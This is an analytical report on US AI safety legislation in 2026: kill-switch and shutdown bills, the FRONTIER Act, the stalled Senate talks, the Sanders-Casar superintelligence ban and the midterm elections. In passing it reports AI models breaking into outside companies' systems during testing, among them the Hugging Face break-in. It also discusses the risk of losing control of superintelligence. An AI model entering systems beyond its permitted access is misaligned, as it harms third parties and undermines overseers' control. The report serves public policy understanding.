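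Civil liberties groups were more worried about giving the government secret powers over AI. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a House subcommittee in June that secrecy already hides the mistakes of AI systems used for surveillance, and asked Congress for "carefully targeted laws." He spoke before the July bills appeared, but his concerns apply to them. Under both House bills, much of what companies tell the government would be exempt from public records requests. The AI Kill Switch Act would ensure that companies can suspend any user whom the secretary of homeland security considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service.

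Guariglia also pointed out that the NSA had kept software flaws secret to use them for spying, and that criminals and foreign governments later exploited them. Warner's bill would give the same agency early access to models that are extremely good at finding such flaws. The NSA's expertise makes it a natural choice to test these models, but the bill would work better if it required the agency to disclose what it finds.

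Industry critics objected to the cost and reach of the rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Leading AI companies proposed an industry-run body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. They could argue that the science of testing models is too new to write into law, and that Congress would be licensing AI verifiers, a profession that barely exists. But the FRONTIER Act would leave most technical details to rules that officials could revise, and its most expensive duties would fall on a handful of very rich companies.

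Google's conduct that summer weakens the case for leaving disclosure to the companies. Google learned in July that its models had also broken into outside systems during tests but disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September, as Willison (2026) noted. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. The FRONTIER Act might not have settled whether Google had to disclose them, because it does not define "loss of control."

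The shutdown powers also create a diplomatic problem, because other countries depend on American models. Politico reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" the day before Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with that name. Both House bills would give the power to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire, so a president could press the secretary to spare a favored company or punish one that had refused the government's demands. The FRONTIER Act guards against this better, since its orders expire and the secretary must publish the final ones and justify them to Congress and the courts.

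## September 2026: extinction warnings and failed Senate talks

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. The post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Lawmakers had heard similar warnings from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023, but few people outside the field had paid attention.

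Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. In that case, he added, "most people could die."

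Coxon was describing what AI developers thought possible by 2030, Hubinger gave odds for a longer period, and Christiano's forecast applied only if companies built superintelligence with methods like today's. A lawmaker could accept all three statements and still think extinction unlikely. Geoffrey Hinton had already put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." Axios suggested that researchers often use such figures to express deep uncertainty, while the public hears them as if an aircraft maker's head of safety had given one-in-ten odds of disaster.

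Some people took Hubinger's post for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion. But a company trying to attract investors has little reason to tell them it doesn't know how to control its future product.

On September 12 Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Other executives were also asking for government oversight. Three days earlier, OpenAI had emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation," according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). In 2025 Sam Altman had opposed requiring government approval for releases. The mandatory safety requirements OpenAI now wanted need not include such approval, so the company's tone may have changed more than its position.

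### Reactions in Washington

Congress was in recess when Coxon resigned, so members first responded with posts and letters. Ted Lieu repeated his call for kill switches. Ro Khanna published a five-step plan that included certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and asked for answers by October 1. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

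House Democrats met privately about AI on September 15. The next day Bernie Sanders held a closed briefing for colleagues. The planned speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Sen. Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing*, Business Standard, 2026).

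Speaker Mike Johnson warned against haste, argued that emergency regulation would help China, and largely deferred to the White House. On September 14 President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy." He also said the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

Trump was right that some existing laws apply to AI companies, but they don't cover the summer's incidents well. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Prosecutors would struggle to use it against a company whose model broke into another firm's systems if no one at the company intended the break-in. No federal law required the companies to test their models for this behavior or to report it.

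Trump repeated his view on September 22 at the United Nations, where he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins." John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, was less dismissive. He told reporters on September 14 that Congress could put guardrails around the most consequential threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. By then he was negotiating a bill to do so.

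### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks

Thune decided what reached the Senate floor, and Ted Cruz chaired the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI testers work. Amy Klobuchar was the leading Democrat in the talks, and the bill would need Democratic votes to reach 60. No other frontier bill had backers with this much control over whether it advanced. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said this was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week.

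AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft of the bill by September 10, two days after Coxon resigned, so his resignation probably added urgency to talks that had already begun. LaCasse, however, attributes the bill largely to the resignation.

The senators did not publish the draft, so its contents are known mainly from aides and lobbyists. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, describes the main ideas. Developers would have a duty of care to take reasonable steps against harm from their models. The secretary of commerce could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps and send government auditors to test its products.

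The secretary could ask for this proof before anyone had been hurt. A negligence lawsuit comes only after an injury, so it would do little to protect people from a pandemic. The auditors would work for the government, whereas the FRONTIER Act would rely mostly on licensed private verifiers. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable." If the law did not define it, companies would learn what it meant from the secretary's demands and later from judges.

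The senators also described the bill's scope differently. Cruz wrote on X that it would deal with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the greatest risks from AI models and wanted developers to test the models with government experts. If Cruz's description was complete, the bill would not have covered a model that broke into other companies' computers or escaped its developer's control, the dangers behind the summer's letters and much of the alarm in September. A narrow bill would still have been easier for Republicans to support, because they would not have had to believe in superintelligence to worry about a homemade virus.

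### Who would have to go to court

The negotiators were also discussing how the government could stop the release of a model it considered unsafe. Companies would be able to challenge such a decision in federal court, but the senators had not settled how much power officials would have.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on October 1. On September 25, government testers get it to give detailed help with making a dangerous virus. The company replies that its filters will block such requests in the public version.

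If the secretary can block the release by order, the model stays off the market while the company sues. A mistaken order could cost the company months of sales, and an administration could use the threat of one to punish a company it disliked. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the company can release the model on October 1 unless a judge acts within six days. A mistaken release could be permanent, because no court can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Congress could reduce both problems by letting the secretary block a release for a few weeks and requiring a judge to approve anything longer. The FRONTIER Act would also make the first emergency order temporary, but it would let the secretary issue a longer one without a judge's approval.

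According to Reuters' sources, the part of the bill containing the court provisions would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If the federal duty had applied only to biological and nuclear threats but the preemption of state laws had covered every catastrophic risk, Congress would have removed some state protections without replacing them. California's frontier law, for example, also covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

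States also kept adding laws. LaCasse describes two more that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed. One directs a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of frontier models, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. These laws gave companies more reason to want preemption and California's senators more reason to oppose it.

### How the talks stalled

The senators' disagreement became public almost immediately. On September 9, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, raised concerns on X about the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators differed over how far the bill should go.

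By September 16, the window for passing anything before the midterms was "essentially shut," according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session and that he was "frustrated by that."

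The public evidence does not show which issue stopped the talks. Preemption is a likely cause because it had divided the same senators a year earlier, but they also had not agreed on the bill's scope or the power to block releases. Trump's position made a compromise less attractive to both parties. Republicans would have had to vote against their president's wishes, and Democrats would have given up state laws for a bill he seemed unlikely to sign.

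### Kennedy's emergency button

Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. Kennedy told the Senate that recursive self-improvement could, in the worst case, put a model beyond effective human control, according to A News.

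Under Kennedy's bill, the company would decide when to shut down its AI. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Kennedy's bill would give the president less power over AI companies, but it depends on a company being willing to shut down its own product when that might cost it billions of dollars.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it. He also thought the mandate was so open-ended that it could reach AI systems throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another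 study could cause more delay.

Paul's worry about scope is reasonable for any bill that does not define "advanced" tightly. The usual remedy is a threshold, such as the $100 million in computing power in Lieu and Moran's bill, which would leave out nearly all medical software. Doctors would not have to build anything then, but they could still lose software they rely on. If a hospital's prescription software runs on a frontier model and the developer shuts that model down, the software stops working too. A good shutdown law would have to account for such customers, perhaps by requiring backup systems for essential services.

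Congress's record supports Kennedy on the question of another study. Neither the Senate's 2023 forums nor the 2024 House task force produced a clear finding on superintelligence, the subject Paul wanted the committee to study.

### The AI Safety Board bill

Democrats made a separate request for a bill to create an AI Safety Board, which would get access to new models 45 days before their release. Cruz objected, and the bill did not pass.

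Forty-five days is longer than the 21 days in Warner's bill and the 30 days in Trump's voluntary program. A longer period gives testers more time to find dangerous abilities that standard tests miss. It is also harder on companies, since a few weeks can matter when competitors release new models every few months. Like Warner's bill, this one might have missed dangers that appear while a company is still testing a model, as they did at Hugging Face.

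Cruz's objection stopped a mandatory testing rule while he was saying he wanted a law on catastrophic risks, but the two are compatible. Committee chairs often object when colleagues try to pass a bill on their subject without a markup. Cruz may also have preferred the bill he was negotiating, which would have provided for government testing too, though apparently with preemption attached. His objection is therefore good evidence that he opposed this bill on these terms, but not that he opposed all testing.

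### The voluntary accord

Trump's alternative to legislation was a voluntary accord with AI executives. Unlike the bills in Congress, it did not need the votes of 60 senators. But a voluntary accord does not legally bind the companies that sign it or cover competitors that don't, and new executives or a new president could abandon it.

In August the White House shared the outline of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models with a handful of companies but did not publish the details, so neither Congress nor the public could tell whether a company was meeting the terms. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, LaCasse reports.

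Sanders thought the companies' earlier promises showed why voluntary commitments were not enough. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. In his office's September release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. Each company would decide for itself when the danger was great enough to stop. Greg Casar, Sanders's partner in the House, said that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

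### When Sanders and Casar introduced their ban

Sanders and Casar wanted to go much further than the Senate negotiators. Sources disagree about when they introduced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) both give September 3. But in a release that day, Sanders called the legislation "forthcoming," and Axios noted that its full text was not yet public.

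The announcement came on September 3. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The Senate sent its bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and the House sent its bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

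Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between their early September summary and a later release. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the threshold at AI that could "match or exceed" people, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, raises the threshold to AI that exceeds people "across most domains," which leaves out AGI that only equals them. Both versions include the clause on systems that could disempower humanity.

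### What the act would ban and pause

The act has a permanent ban and a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could legally own or fund a banned system, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026).

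The rule on precursors would probably matter more than the ban on superintelligence. If the sponsors are right that people could not control a superintelligence, a law that applied only once one existed would come too late. The act assigns a new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that could overthrow the government might prevent this. The precursor rule is meant to catch systems earlier, and it could extend the ban to systems close to current ones.

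The pause would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A new secretary of AI would adjust this threshold every year to account for improvements in algorithms, without another vote in Congress. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

The pause's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A data center with 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, can perform roughly 10^19 operations a second if the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. It would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in nearly four months. The pause would therefore cover many more companies than the other bills, including some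 that are well behind the leaders.

The pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Because the president would appoint the secretary, the act gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. An administration that disliked AI could delay for years, while one that liked AI could quickly issue weak rules. The closest recent precedent is the Department of Homeland Security, which began work within months of its founding law in 2002 but was assembled mostly from existing agencies.

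### The new department and the penalties

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet department with a board of scientific advisers. Companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and need the department's approval before deploying it. This is close to the license Altman proposed to senators in 2023, but it would apply earlier, before a company trains the system. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

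Company decision-makers and people acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking certain rules. The sponsors compare these prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who did not make the decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorization to operate, forfeit assets and intellectual property, and be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

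"Recklessly" sets a lower bar for conviction than the FRONTIER Act, which would imprison people only for willfully violating an emergency order. Prosecutors under that act would have to show that defendants knew what they were doing. A person acts recklessly by consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an executive who went ahead with a training run after staff had warned that it might produce a banned system could be guilty even if the executive hoped it would not. Such a rule would make executives listen to their safety teams, but it might also make them less willing to ask those teams for a written opinion.

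### Objections to the ban

Many critics worry that a pause in the United States would let China catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The act would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls, but the pause would begin without waiting for them. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports talking to China but not pausing first, because Reagan put new missiles in Europe while he negotiated. The sponsors could better answer the critics with the point behind Mark Beall's two races, that winning is worthless if nobody can control the result.

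Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group concerned about superintelligence, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the subject seriously. But he did not endorse their bill and called for "a more measured approach." His group was a natural ally, so his response suggests that the sponsors would have had trouble winning over senators in the middle.

The wording of the pause is also a problem because companies that could not modify a covered system might be unable to fix a safety flaw in a model that millions of people were already using. The final rules could make an exception for repairs, but those rules would not exist until the pause was about to end.

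Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of current development. A few endorsements are little evidence of what most AI workers think, but they make it harder to argue that only people who do not understand the technology want to ban it.

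The act's sponsors knew it had almost no chance in a Republican Congress. It gave Democrats a position to the left of the FRONTIER Act and made the other bills look moderate. The alternative of 20 years in prison might have made a duty of care easier for Amodei and Altman to accept.

### How far Ted Cruz moved

Cruz had more influence over these bills than almost anyone else, and he had spent years arguing for light regulation. At a hearing in May 2025 he cited the internet policy of the 1990s as a model for AI. The next month he tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations that hindered them. All three efforts were based on the assumption that government was more likely to do harm than the companies were.

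By the fall of 2026 he was calling some of AI's risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted a law to deal with them. He had mentioned "potential threats" at his 2016 hearing, but only in passing. He was also willing to discuss a bill that would let officials test a private company's product and perhaps block its release. He probably would not have accepted such a bill in 2025, when he complained that the states regulated too much.

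Cruz was more consistent about preemption. The draft he discussed with Klobuchar would still have overridden state laws, like his moratorium. In 2025 he had offered the states only access to broadband money in return, and a year later he was offering federal safety rules. A skeptic could say he offered the rules to get preemption past the Democrats, and his narrow description of the bill, limited to biological and nuclear threats, partly supports that view. But he did not need to call the risks frightening to make that bargain, and calling them frightening put him at odds with a president who was calling efforts to limit AI a conspiracy.

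His votes show much less change, because he has had few chances to vote. In 2025 he was one of the 99 senators who voted against his own moratorium. His committee approved the chatbot bills of August 2026, including one of his own, by voice vote. The Senate has never held a roll call on safety rules for frontier models. His clearest formal act on that subject in this period was to object to the AI Safety Board bill.

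## October to December 2026: the election and the plans of the next Congress

When Americans voted on November 3, the Senate talks were still stalled and no frontier safety bill had passed either chamber. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Greg Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake," according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Polls show that voters are uneasy about AI, but show much less clearly what voters want Congress to do.

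### The exit polls

In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called it a major factor. Crowell & Moring says the question covered AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centers. With either wording, the poll doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of human extinction.

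The total of 56 percent also overstates how much the issue mattered, because a voter can call several issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. The podcaster Rob Wiblin guesses in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans.

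Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI will do society more harm than good. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast," the Associated Press reported. Someone worried only about jobs or deepfakes could have given both answers, so neither number measures fear of losing control of AI.

### Anger about data centers

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers and related construction, including a ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers, reports their August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans.

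When opponents explained their reasons in their own words, 28 percent cited environmental damage, the most common answer, while 15 percent cited quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and that group would include people who worry about many things besides loss of control.

The two concerns overlap. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good generally oppose having a data center nearby, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent people's fear "about being replaced by AI." Data centers are also one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on.

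But Congress can respond to concerns about data centers without addressing the safety of frontier models. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, have federal energy regulators protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. A senator could vote for that bill and tell voters that Congress had acted on AI without taking a position on safety rules for frontier models.

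### Campaign money

Two political networks spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

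According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the Public First network spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. The Leading the Future network spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's win rate was higher mainly because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI.

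The two groups fought most directly over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the state's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. The fight also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees protested and Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million.

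Groups tied to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two Republican House candidates backed by the network, one in Montana and one in North Carolina, also lost.

These defeats are weak evidence that AI money cannot win elections, because the networks mostly stayed out of close races in November. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Their total spending was also small compared with the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election.

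Donors did not always get the policies they wanted, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails." But a group that opposes regulation can block it with just enough senators to sustain a filibuster, or a president willing to veto it.

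### The vote arithmetic

The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats, including the independents who sit with them, all vote the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

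With 259 House seats, Democrats could pass a bill even if 41 of their members voted against it. They would need 31 Republicans to override a veto, or 28 if Democrats also won the three seats left unassigned by the count of 259 to 173. Absences could lower the number further, since an override takes two-thirds of those voting. If 15 Republicans didn't vote, the threshold would fall from 290 to 280, and Democrats would need 21 more votes.

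Winning over four Republican senators is realistic. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both sponsored bills on frontier models, so a bill that suited them would need two more Republicans. Overriding a veto is much harder, because at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to vote openly against a president of their own party. Each Democrat who defected would raise the number of Republicans needed in that chamber by one.

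Trump's signature may therefore matter more than the filibuster. He still opposes binding rules, but his administration has asked companies to do some of what the bills would require. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. A law making such audits permanent would be a smaller step for him than a licensing law.

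Wiblin suggests starting with measures that might win over both parties, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, reporting incidents to Congress, and protecting whistleblowers. He also recommends using must-pass bills, which are harder for a president to veto. But the measures most likely to attract 67 senators would also change companies' behavior the least.

### The new caucus

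On November 19 George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the dangers the group will address. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable, given the White House's position, that seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans. Including the three co-chairs, of whom Moran is a Republican, the count is eight of 29.

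If all eight returned in January and voted to override a veto, the House would still be 23 votes short.

A caucus is an informal group that cannot approve bills or compel anyone to testify. This one plans to endorse bipartisan bills, help offices find outside experts, and give members outside the responsible committees a way to take part. Its most practical idea is to have developers, experts and officials brief members soon after an AI incident. In August OpenAI took three weeks to answer Casar's questions about the Hugging Face break-in, and it withheld its logs. Such briefings could get members answers sooner, but the caucus could not force a company to disclose more.

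Its members also disagree about the remedy. Whitesides said that doing nothing and banning AI altogether were not the only options. Casar and Ro Khanna, who joined his caucus, support a ban on superintelligence. Jay Obernolte wrote a bill that would let companies keep building more capable models unless a catastrophe was imminent.

### Bills on recursive self-improvement

According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. Instead, his co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a different version of the bill on November 19. Her version would adopt floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Trahan has said she is still talking with Obernolte, but he has not formally joined her.

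The July version already covered models that companies use internally and would have required the largest developers to report regularly on the risks. The new requirement deals specifically with companies that use those models to build their successors. Officials would learn how much of this work AI was doing, and with how little supervision. However, Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three leading frontier proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards.

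They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released it as a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. (Mark Warner's July framework contains a separate proposal with the same name.)

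The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models improve or the inputs used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, officials could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because officials can count chips but would have to agree on how to measure capability.

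Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost at once. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its rules would start on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before he leaves office.

The third proposal, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the license Sam Altman described to senators in 2023. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations for evaluations. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

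Maria Cantwell is in line to succeed Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, so her views may matter more than most. Her framework would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. These reports would come after the incidents, and the framework leaves open who decides when self-improvement has become unsafe.

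Khanna plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of federal safeguards was in place. It would also make it a crime to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations, and punish employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. A broad definition of "capable" could ban models that companies sell today.

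AI companies are offering lawmakers their own draft legislation. In October, Anthropic presented a bill that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. These thresholds are nearly the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but he still opposed a full pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

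| Proposal | Treatment of recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|
| Cantwell's framework | Report it promptly if it is unsafe |
| Trahan's FRONTIER Act outline | Disclose it and submit to audits |
| Amodei's outline | Possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Obey federal limits on speed and keep people involved |
| Khanna's planned bill | Stop until federal safeguards exist |
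| Abdul El-Sayed's framework | Stop permanently |

### Newly elected members

El-Sayed, a Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race, based his framework on the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence. He would add a ban on recursive self-improvement, an independent AI safety agency, and a requirement to report breaches. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause in AI development. He is one of the few candidates to explicitly link the two issues.

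Scott Wiener has more experience writing AI laws than almost anyone in Congress. As a California state senator, he wrote the safety bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and the narrower one Newsom signed a year later. He won the San Francisco seat held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the vetoed bill. His plan for Congress includes safety standards that independent experts would verify, fines for companies that violate them, and protections for whistleblowers. He also wants to revive the U.S. Digital Service to advise federal agencies on AI.

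Manny Rutinel, a Democrat elected in Colorado, helped write that state's 2024 AI law, which the legislature later weakened. Public First supported both Rutinel and Wiener. New members rarely control a committee's agenda, but these two have already negotiated AI bills with the companies that lobby Congress.

### The fight over an AI committee

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders on September 9 to create a select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar request two weeks later. Luján argued in his letter that AI does not fit within "a single policy lane" and that informal working groups cannot build lasting expertise (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He wanted the new committee to coordinate the existing ones without replacing them.

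The idea then entered the Senate Democrats' leadership race. John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement from both Chuck Schumer and his challenger, Chris Van Hollen, while urging each to create a select committee. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer had not taken a position when Democrats reelected him on December 1. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel.

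Incoming committee chairs have practical reasons to resist a new AI panel. Some have spent two years in the minority preparing AI bills and could lose control of them just as they gain the power to schedule votes. Others worry that the panel would complicate work already under way. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, did not immediately endorse the plan. Cruz, who is about to lose his chairmanship, said it "makes no sense" to take the issue away from existing committees.

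Van Hollen offered a compromise on November 22. Existing committees would continue with bills they could finish soon, while the joint panel worked on proposals covering several subjects, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. He also wanted the Senate to vote sooner on bills with broad bipartisan support in committee. Faster votes could help more than a new panel, because several AI bills have cleared a committee and then waited for a floor vote.

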